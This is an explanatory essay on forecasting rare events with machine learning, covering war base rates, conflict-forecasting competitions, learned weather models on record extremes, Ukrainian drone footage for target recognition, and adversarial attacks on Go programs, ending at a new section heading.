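Bai and colleagues tried to predict failures in two simulated tasks by removing the easy cases first. In one, a spacecraft must land on the Moon without crashing, and in the other, a two-legged robot must cross obstacles without falling. Ordinary records outnumbered failures by 12,600 to one for the lander and 15,600 to one for the walker.

In the first stage, a model learns to score failures above ordinary records, and engineers discard everything below a threshold. A second model trains on the remaining records, with one branch learning from a balanced sample and the other from the natural mix. The third stage fine-tunes the last layers of that model using only runs that ended in failure.

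| Stage | Lander: failures caught | Lander: ordinary records rejected | Walker: failures caught | Walker: ordinary records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first | 99.27% | 95.02% | 87.60% | 79.35% |
| After the second | 99.13% | 98.41% | 90.12% | 88.72% |
| After the third | 99.18% | 99.06% | 93.09% | 91.66% |

The first stage reduced the lander's imbalance to about 630 to one, within the range that Liu and Feng think ordinary remedies can handle. The walker's imbalance was still about 3,700 to one, which may partly explain its weaker results.

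If ordinary records are as common as in the training data, rejecting 99.06% of them still leaves about 120 false alarms per crash for the lander and about 1,300 per fall for the walker. This contradicts Bai and colleagues' statement that their method achieves high precision, meaning that most of its alarms are real. So many false alarms might be acceptable if an alarm only makes a robot slow down, but they would be intolerable in a system that warns of nuclear attack. The first stage also needs enough failures to learn from. A simulator can produce thousands, but the number of past wars is fixed.

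### Borrowing from more common events

A model can also learn first from a related event with more examples. Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, presumably because they already know a lot about the world, and suggest that large language models could supply similar background knowledge.

For war, the natural candidates are lesser confrontations. Under the standard definitions, set out in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, an interstate war involves at least 1,000 battle deaths, while a militarised dispute includes any deliberate threat, display or use of force between states. Disputes are therefore far more numerous, but their causes may differ from those of war. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* (2024) took a published model of how economic ties affect disputes, replaced disputes with wars as the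 outcome, and found no effect. It may have missed a real effect because there are so few wars, but the result doesn't support treating disputes as small wars.

Adding civil wars to the data would have a similar drawback. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, notes that civil wars are about three times as numerous as interstate wars but have different causes, so pooling the two would muddle the analysis.

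### How often wars between states begin

Clauset counts 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, with a new one starting every 1.91 years on average. Only 24 of them were large, meaning more than about 26,600 battle deaths.

The timing of wars is consistent with a Poisson process, in which wars start at random at a constant average rate. If that is right, the number of years since the last war doesn't help predict when the next will begin. Individual wars might still be predictable, since the global total could look random even if each war had clear warning signs. But a forecaster looking for those signs has at most 95 examples from 180 years, during which weapons, alliances and the number of states all changed enormously.

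When events are rare, it is hard to tell even whether their base rate has changed. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. The risk may have fallen, but there are too few large wars to show it. When Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century to become statistically significant.

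### Forecasting competitions

Most current forecasting systems predict deaths in all conflicts involving a government, including civil wars, which gives them much more data. One of the best known is VIEWS, an early-warning system run by researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 13 teams forecast monthly deaths by country, or for squares about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East. Even with civil wars included, 87% of the monthly figures for countries and 99% of those for squares were zero.

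Each team gave probabilities for different death tolls. The main score measures how far these were from the actual toll, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the error in deaths. The organisers also scored some very simple rules on past years, using data up to the previous October:

| Rule for each country | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
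| No deaths anywhere | 24.13 | 87.34 | 120.97 | 53.54 | 56.84 |
| The latest month's toll continues | 20.17 | 85.61 | 131.02 | 678.96 | 158.16 |
| The country's past 12 months repeat | 14.48 | 76.85 | 124.00 | 50.36 | 49.36 |
| Random months from any country, past 20 years | 23.58 | 86.63 | 120.25 | 52.72 | 56.17 |

Predicting a repeat of the past 12 months was the best rule on average, because most violence occurs in wars that are already under way. In 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, this rule did worse than predicting no deaths anywhere. By 2023 the data included the war in Ukraine, and the rule was ahead again. The ends of wars are also hard to predict. The score of 679 in 2023 probably comes mostly from Ethiopia, where an extremely deadly war ended in November 2022, just after the data stopped.

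The teams also had to forecast the future, from July 2024 to June 2025. In February 2025, PRIO reported that a benchmark based on the past 12 months was ahead of every team for both countries and squares. One entry, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), beat similar benchmarks by only small margins in forecasts up to a year ahead. It predicted where deaths would occur better than when. In one example, it gave a tiny chance of violence in a square where many people then died.

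These scores average over all places and months, so they mix the start of new wars with the continuation of old ones. The VIEWS model identified seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024, a record PRIO calls strong, but someone could have produced much of that list by looking up where people were already fighting. Another model, from *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), used only the pattern of past violence and still outperformed the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also had political and economic data. The newer model is better at forecasting overall, but probably no better at predicting new wars.

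In an earlier VIEWS competition, even sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks of conflict in peaceful places, and a rule that predicted no change beat most of them. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) argues that models built on past violence cannot predict when a new conflict will appear. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) introduces a model that matches recent patterns of violence to similar ones in the past. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, it predicted that 8 map squares would have more than seven deaths. VIEWS predicted 19, and the actual number was 7. But the new model cannot forecast an outbreak where there has been no recent fighting, because it has no pattern to match.

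Hegre and colleagues favour probabilities partly because a single number hides this kind of risk. A 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120 gives an average of 1.2 deaths, the same as a 40% chance of none and a 60% chance of two. The first forecast might justify sending a mediator, but a model that reports only the average gives the same output for both.

Language models can use news and history in addition to death counts. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could predict if conflict in a country would escalate, ease, remain stable or be absent over the next month. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time for Sudan but only 27% for Ethiopia and 17% for Somalia. Its other scores for Sudan are exactly what a model would get by giving the same answer every month. Adding retrieved information lowered accuracy in four of the five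 countries tested and left it unchanged in the fifth.

Today's models are far more capable and might do much better, but their training data describe how past crises ended. A fair test therefore needs wars that began after a model's training data end. At the rate Clauset found, it would take about 19 years for ten new interstate wars to begin.

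## Can a model predict an event more extreme than any it was trained on?

Weather forecasting offers the best evidence on this question because heatwaves and storms break records every year, and forecasters know within days what happened. Researchers can also remove the worst storms from the training data, retrain the model and test whether it can still forecast them.

A physical weather model solves the equations of atmospheric motion step by step, starting from the current weather. It approximates processes too small for its grid, such as individual thunderstorms, but its equations work the same way whether or not the weather breaks a historical record. A purely learned model lacks these equations. It learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes over six or twelve hours, then repeats that step on its own output to forecast further ahead. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of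 past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physical model. Learned models run thousands of times faster than physical ones and now beat them on most average scores.

### Removing strong storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on FourCastNet, a learned weather model from Nvidia, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and lower central pressure means a stronger storm. The team took ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same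 amount of data but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms followed the first day of strengthening, but then predicted almost no further strengthening as the pressure neared 988 hPa, and its typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than the 988 hPa limit, it predicted that the storm would weaken. It therefore forecast devastating storms as moderate ones, with no sign that anything was wrong. Ordinary tests would not have caught the problem, because this version matched the others on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of the strong ones.

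The model's training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Sun and colleagues think these storms did not help because they get their energy differently from tropical storms and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure.

Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. The team trained one version without strong storms from the Western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic. Each correctly forecast that every test storm in the region whose strong storms it had not seen would strengthen, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. Both versions still did worse overall than the full model, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

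Extrapolation means predicting an intensity beyond anything in the training data, while relocation means applying a known pattern in a new place. FourCastNet failed at extrapolation but partly succeeded at relocation. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes another apparent case of relocation. Two learned models forecast the 2024 Dubai rainstorm up to eight days ahead, although it produced roughly twice as much rain as any storm in their training data for that region. They could probably do so because the data included similar storms elsewhere.

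FourCastNet seems to have failed mainly because it lacked examples of strong storms, rather than because it had not learned the physics. Sun and colleagues checked whether its forecasts kept the balance between wind and pressure found in real cyclones. Near the storm's centre they did not, but the full version did no better and still forecast strong storms. The team expects newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but it tested only FourCastNet, partly because newer models are expensive to retrain.

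### Physical models win on broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on real record-breaking weather instead of retraining them. They looked for places where heat, cold or wind in 2018 or 2020 went beyond the local extreme for 1979–2017. According to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, they chose those years because the data were available. For 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Each grid point is counted separately, so a single heatwave can produce many records.

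The study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. The learned models mostly outperformed HRES across all weather, but HRES was better for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a limited ability to extrapolate.

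### Why scoring only the extremes is misleading

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue that this pattern of errors does not show a failure to extrapolate. Each model in Zhang's study gives a single forecast. Such models usually learn by minimising squared error, which pushes them towards the average of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather. Even a perfect forecast of that average will be too low on days that turn out extreme.

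Suppose the available information implies that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The ideal average forecast is 38°C. If the local record is 40°C, then on the days that break it this forecast is about 3 degrees too low on average. On days above 42°C it is about 4.7 degrees too low. The forecast has not changed, and over all days its errors cancel out. In general, if *Z* is the outcome, μ its mean given what the forecaster knows, and *u* the threshold, the average error on the selected days is

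$\mu - E[Z \mid Z > u] < 0$

Raising *u* removes the mildest of the selected days, so the error cannot shrink. An average also breaks records less often than the weather does. A model that extrapolates well could therefore show both faults that Zhang and colleagues found.

However, this argument does not explain why HRES did better. HRES simulates one possible future. If that future were a random pick from the same bell curve, the forecast would be too low by the same average amount on record days, and its squared error would be larger.

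The choice of reference data may account for part of it. Nobody has perfect measurements of the weather everywhere on the globe, so researchers score forecasts against either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the starting point for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. The table gives typical errors (root mean square) two days ahead, with records identified using ERA5.

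| Model | Record heat, scored against ERA5 | Record heat, scored against ECMWF's analysis | Record wind, scored against ERA5 | Record wind, scored against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

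Changing only the reference moves HRES from worst to best for heat, but HRES is best for wind with either reference, so the wind result is the more robust part of Zhang's finding. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to ECMWF's analysis and scored them against that analysis, and HRES still outperformed them.

A forecast that is always too mild can still be useful if stronger forecasts reliably precede stronger weather. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to each model's forecasts before comparing them. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking stayed largely the same at record-breaking thresholds. But the correction was fitted to the same data used for scoring, so forecasters might not get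 all of the benefit in practice.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Ensembles avoid the problem of averages. An ensemble is a set of forecasts of different possible outcomes, and the share of them that break a record serves as the probability of a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022. It also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a standard statistical correction.

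The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a record was broken and 0 if not. The first and last columns below are for forecasts three days ahead, and the middle column is for forecasts up to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records that occurred for each one forecast |
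|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The learned ensembles scored best and predicted almost the right number of records. Simple statistical correction removed biases that had caused many of ECMWF's misses, but the corrected ensemble then predicted too many records. These results use ECMWF's analysis as the reference. Results against ERA5 were mixed, so the team also checked the forecasts against data from 5,778 weather stations, where the learned ensembles again beat the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble. About half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF.

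Wessel and colleagues defined a record as any value above the 1979–2017 maximum. Van Velthoven and colleagues moved the baseline to 1979–2021, which is a stricter test because WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021. They scored four learned ensembles and ECMWF's ensemble, mainly against ERA5, penalising both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than ECMWF's on record heat, and 55–62% better on heat that exceeded the record by two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes.

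That second result is weaker than it looks, because only 28 cases were that extreme, some probably from the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble predicted about eight times as many such cases as occurred, and the learned ensembles did better mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than ECMWF's, although scoring only those cases favours a system that predicts too many extremes. The evidence for cold is better, because all four learned ensembles did better than ECMWF's on the extreme cases that occurred. For wind, only one of the four did better at every threshold and forecast range.

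All of these records are also local. The United Kingdom first reached 40°C in July 2022, but a model trained on global data has many examples of hotter days elsewhere. It may be able to forecast such a day by applying what it learned from other places, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms from the training data for the whole world. Learned ensembles could therefore forecast record heat better and still fail on a storm stronger than any in their data. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out such a limit.

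### A storm's path and its strength

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble to the actual positions of about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough data to score. GenCast, the best learned ensemble on the earlier storms, beat ECMWF's on 68% of 106 storms.

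Good forecasts of a cyclone's path are only weak evidence that a model can extrapolate, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare. A cyclone's strength is a better test, and the learned models did worse on it. In 2025 they underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. This may be partly because the models were trained on ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds. Their storms remained about as weak as ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's analysis.

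The results for paths are also mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark in which an American physical ensemble beat learned ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physical model on 104 typhoons. Pangu-Weather's position errors were 13.5% smaller on ordinary typhoons and 32.9% smaller on the 7 that looped, but 9.4% larger on the 14 that turned suddenly. Looping typhoons were the rarest group, so rarity alone cannot explain the larger errors on sudden turns, though both groups are small.

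### How much evidence there is

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies, found in a search on 30 October 2026, that compare learned and physical forecasts of extremes. Only a handful deal explicitly with record-breaking events. These generally favour physical models, but almost all of them test learned models that give a single forecast. The review left out preprints, including the October 2026 studies of learned ensembles, which favour the ensembles over physical models, at least for record heat and cold.

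Combining physical and machine-learning models gives some of the largest and most consistent gains in the review. One study of the July 2023 floods in northern China used a physical model of the region but took the surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model, instead of an American physical model. This change extended useful forecasts of extreme rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5.

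### Generating storms that nobody has seen

Giving rare events more weight in training cannot help if the data contain none of them. Sun and colleagues suggest adding strong storms simulated with physical models to the training data, though nobody has yet worked out how to fit these storms into realistic global weather. Other researchers generate unseen storms to help engineers and emergency planners prepare.

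*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents StormGen, a learned model that takes the first hours of a rainstorm in south-east Texas and generates ways it could continue. The team withheld 96 sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave StormGen the start of each one and asked for an extreme storm, without specifying how long or intense it should be. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak.

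This is more encouraging than the FourCastNet result, but the task was easier. The team told StormGen that the storm would be extreme, so the test does not show whether it can predict which storms will become extreme. A withheld storm also only had to exceed the training data in its combination of duration and peak, not in either one alone. The generated storms tend to be too wet. For Harvey, the median version put 268 mm of rain on a Houston catchment in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues say the storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such floods will happen.

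Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, altered a real hurricane instead. Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022, and they wanted to make it turn west and hit the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that solves physical equations and adds learned corrections. They ran a two-day forecast, calculated which small changes to the starting weather would bring the result closer to the target, and applied them. They repeated this 1,000 times, with a penalty for large changes. The final storm turned west and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, making it stronger than Sandy, which reached about 940 hPa.

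None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to this storm. The method can find a plausible disaster, but it does not estimate how likely that disaster is. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, and Hakim and Agrawal do not know how much that matters.

### What carries over to other fields

Anyone with enough data can repeat Sun's experiment by retraining a model without the most extreme cases and then testing it on them. For a model that forecasts deaths in war, this would mean removing the deadliest wars from the training data. The same scoring problem would also arise. If analysts judge a warning system only on attacks that happened, a system that always predicts an attack will score best.

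Relocation is less reliable outside weather. It worked between oceans because the same physical processes drive tropical cyclones in both. Two wars may look alike in the data but have different causes, and there are no equations for checking whether a pattern from one applies to the other. A simulator of war also can't be based on laws as well tested as those Hakim and Agrawal used to turn Fiona west.

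Researchers also get new atmospheric data every day, so they could discover within a few years that learned models predicted record-breaking weather to be milder than it was, and then test a new kind of model. Unlike an enemy, the atmosphere never changes its behavior to defeat a forecast.

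## What can be learned from a war that is under way?

Wars between states are rare, but many kinds of events happen very often during a long one. Drones over Ukraine film tanks, guns and other drones every day, and the Ukrainian government now stores this video, labels part of it and lets companies train models on it. This footage is the strongest evidence against the claim that war yields no data, and that argument is largely right for tasks such as spotting a Russian tank from the air.

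### What the two sides collect

Some training data from the war began as a by-product of other work. Gizmodo's *Ukraine is using millions of hours of drone footage to train AI* describes OCHI, a system built to show the army video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. The group running OCHI later realised the recordings could train AI. It had about 2 million hours of footage and was adding more than six terabytes a day.

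Video of this kind can train a recogniser only after somebody has labelled it, usually by drawing a box around each object and naming it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled frames. Most come from DELTA, the army's battle-management system, and they show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. If these frames were spread over OCHI's 2 million hours of video, there would be one for every 24 minutes, so labels are much scarcer than footage. If a labeller mistakes a decoy for a tank, the model learns the same mistake, but the ministry did not explain who does the labelling or how often the labels are wrong.

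Five million frames also provide fewer than five million independent examples. The frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world*. If there were 50,000 flights, each supplied 100 frames on average, and many of those probably show the same vehicle a few seconds apart. Engineers who split such frames at random into training and test sets will put near-copies in both, which inflates the test score. The test is fairer if they hold back whole flights, or better still whole months.

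### Who may train on it

A Cabinet resolution of March 2026 set the terms for access to Avengers Labs. The ministry checks that applicants have no owners, managers or businesses tied to Russia and are not under sanctions. Britain became the first foreign partner in August. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the British defence ministry was inviting up to a dozen firms to propose uses. The firms must work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases on a delay to protect soldiers still fighting. Germany had made its own agreement on DELTA data in April, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). Denmark signed a letter of intent in November, according to *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs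 access* (Singsit, 2026).

The Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026 and runs on software from the American company Palantir, is narrower. It holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, especially the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, and the images covered different weather, times of day and sensors. Shaheds are unusually well suited to machine learning for a military target because there are so many of them. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) cites Ukraine's top commander as saying that Russia could make more than 400 a day and planned to reach 1,000.

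Footage has commercial value too. In June 2026, Hale's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train AI for drones. *From Drones to Data*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that private contractors are turning conflict into a marketplace where control of data matters more than supplying guards. The terms are often unclear. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* notes that the public announcements about the Dataroom do not settle who owns the data or whether Palantir may keep any. Palantir's general policy, from 2020, is not to reuse clients' data for its own purposes.

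Russia is doing much the same. In October 2026 its defence ministry announced a service that gives drone developers processed video from combat flights. More than 40 organisations had joined, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). Sputnik is a state outlet, and the number rests on the ministry's claim alone.

### What "70% of targets" leaves out

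Ukraine's ministry says that a detection system trained on the Avengers frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, by day and by night. The ministry did not publish how it arrived at the 70% figure, which appears to be recall, the share of real targets that a system finds.

Recall does not measure false alarms. Suppose 100 Russian vehicles appear in a day's video and the system marks 70 of them. Its recall is 70% whether it also marks 10 wrecks, tractors and Ukrainian vehicles or 1,000 of them, but the share of its marks that are real targets falls from 88% to less than 7%.

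Calculating recall also requires knowing how many targets were present, but analysts can count only the ones that a person or system noticed. If they know of 1,000 vehicles and the system found 700, they will calculate a recall of 70%. If another 500 vehicles sat unnoticed under nets, the true figure is about 47%. Unnoticed targets can only make the published figure too high, and the error grows as the enemy gets better at hiding.

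An average over all targets also combines easy cases, such as a tank on an open road, with hard ones, such as infantry in a wood. It can't be compared with Maven's 60% in 2024, because the two systems processed different images and perhaps used different definitions of a target.

How much the missing numbers matter depends on what happens after a detection. The ministry describes two common uses. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, so a tracking failure will often just waste a drone. In the other, the drone flies to an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts on its instructions. A false alarm can then kill someone the drone has mistaken for a target, so a commander would most want to know the false-alarm rate.

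### Why the data go out of date

An army will change how it uses and disguises its vehicles if it keeps losing them to drones. Adding a net or a welded cage to a tank causes covariate shift, because the tank looks different but the correct label is still "tank". If the army sends fewer tanks and more soldiers on foot, that is label shift. Good decoys cause concept shift, because what looks like a tank in a picture is now often a plywood copy.

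Jamming changes what the camera sends back, and probably also what the army records. If jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, the pilot's station receives no footage to store. The training data is then least likely to include the flights on which a drone most needs to act alone.

An enemy can also exploit a weakness that barely affects the average error rate. Suppose a recogniser misses 2% of uncovered tanks and 60% of tanks under a certain kind of net, and one tank in 50 has the net. Overall it misses about 3%. If the enemy notices and puts the net on every tank, it misses 60%. In general, if $p_i$ is how often situation *i* occurs and $e_i$ is the error rate in it, a test measures the average error $\sum_i p_i e_i$, but an opponent who can choose the situation will push the error towards the largest $e_i$ it can find and has the means to create.

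How quickly new nets or decoys defeat recognisers in Ukraine, and how long retraining takes, is poorly documented. Neither army has much reason to publish this information, and public accounts of the platforms give no such cases. C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact* mentions that drone designs reportedly change every six weeks. This figure is second-hand, and a redesigned drone may look the same to a camera.

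If the figure is roughly right, though, delays matter. Suppose engineers need four weeks to collect footage of a new design, label it, retrain the model, test it and load it onto drones. A model that depends on that footage would then be up to date for two weeks in every six. Skipping the tests would save time, but Vasankari notes that updating a model undermines the earlier assurance that it was safe to use. Foreign firms start further behind because they receive the data late.

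### What Vasankari saw in July 2025

The companies that Vasankari met around Kyiv in July 2025 had mostly not built this cycle of collecting and retraining. For tracking and attack, they fine-tuned YOLO, a family of fast object detectors that anyone can download, or similar pretrained models. Only a few said they focused on collecting field data and using it in their models. The pilots' stations could record video, but Vasankari was told that nobody used the recordings afterwards, at least not in a coordinated way. The companies worked closely with front-line units but not much with one another.

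These are one visitor's impressions of a subject that the companies treated as highly sensitive, and Vasankari calls the analysis largely speculative. They also predate the Dataroom and the opening of Avengers Labs, which both address the lack of coordination. Still, they are a useful check on the ministry's announcements. Ukraine has more combat footage than any other country, but it had been at war for over three years before it gave most of its developers an organised way to train on that footage.

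Much of what Vasankari saw didn't depend on learning from combat. Jamming blocks satellite navigation, so developers had drones work out their position by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite or drone images of the area. A drone could hit a moving target by keeping it at a constant angle in the picture, because two craft that hold a constant bearing while closing will collide, a rule sailors have long used to avoid collisions.

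### An opponent who searches for gaps

The clearest evidence of what a determined opponent can do comes from the board game Go, where researchers can count wins. Programs trained by self-play have played Go far better than any human since the late 2010s, so a shortage of data cannot explain their failures.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on positions and use the outputs, but it had no access to the network's weights.

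The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, so they trained another. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a strength well above the best humans. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

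Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it had found a kind of position that strong players never create and that therefore hardly appeared in KataGo's training. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but the attack worked again after the adversary was trained further against the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and the other was a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. In the table, search is measured in positions examined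 per move.

| Version of the Go program | Attacker | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same | The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more still | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
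| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder to find, and the separately trained attacker almost stopped winning once the program searched further ahead. But every defended program still lost often to some attacker, usually through another variation on the ring. A human beginner can learn to defend against all of these variations from one explanation, whereas the programs mostly learned the ones they had practised.

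In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. This is mildly encouraging for an army, because if a recogniser fails against a new decoy, engineers can probably retrain it quickly once they have pictures of the decoy, although this doesn't help on the day the decoy first appears.

A wartime enemy can't normally play thousands of games against a frozen copy of the other side's system, so the Go attacks are harder to reproduce in war than one would expect from the win rates. But drones that carry their own recogniser sometimes come down in enemy territory, and an enemy can download YOLO and practise on it. The ring attack also won a few percent of games against other Go programs without training against them. An enemy also has more options than a Go player, who may only place a stone or pass, because it can paint, cover, fake or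 jam almost anything.

### What carries over to another war

The rule for hitting a moving target is geometry, so it works anywhere. Navigation by stored images needs new images for each region, many of which an army can collect in peacetime. Recognition transfers less well to other wars. Frames from Ukraine cover snow, mud and summer fields, and they show the Russian equipment that Britain, Germany and Denmark would most expect to face, but they would be much less help in a war at sea against China.

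Britain's first planned use of the partnership shows how much a new setting can differ from the one that supplied the data. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes a trial that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor, intended to protect a defence site from protesters and hostile actors seeking intelligence. Suppose such a system flags 95% of hostile people and 1% of harmless ones. If half the people who approach a position near the front are hostile, about 99% of its alarms are correct. That falls to about 9% at a British base where one in 1,000 is hostile. The system would distinguish hostile from harmless people equally well in both places, but guards at the base who trusted an alarm as much as soldiers at the front do would usually be wrong.

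The number of examples falls fastest as one moves up the chain of command. The war has supplied millions of pictures of vehicles but far fewer battles, and only a handful of decisions about whether to open a new front. The ministry lists forecasting enemy actions among the uses of AI in DELTA but doesn't say how accurate the forecasts are. Vasankari recommends that headquarters record the information officers had along with the plans they drew up, so that models can learn from both, but warns that a model trained this way would converge on one style of thinking. Such records also couldn't show what would have happened if a commander had given a different order. Footage collected since the full-scale invasion began in February 2022 can't teach a model to recognise the weeks before an invasion.

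## What can be learned about an attack that has never happened?

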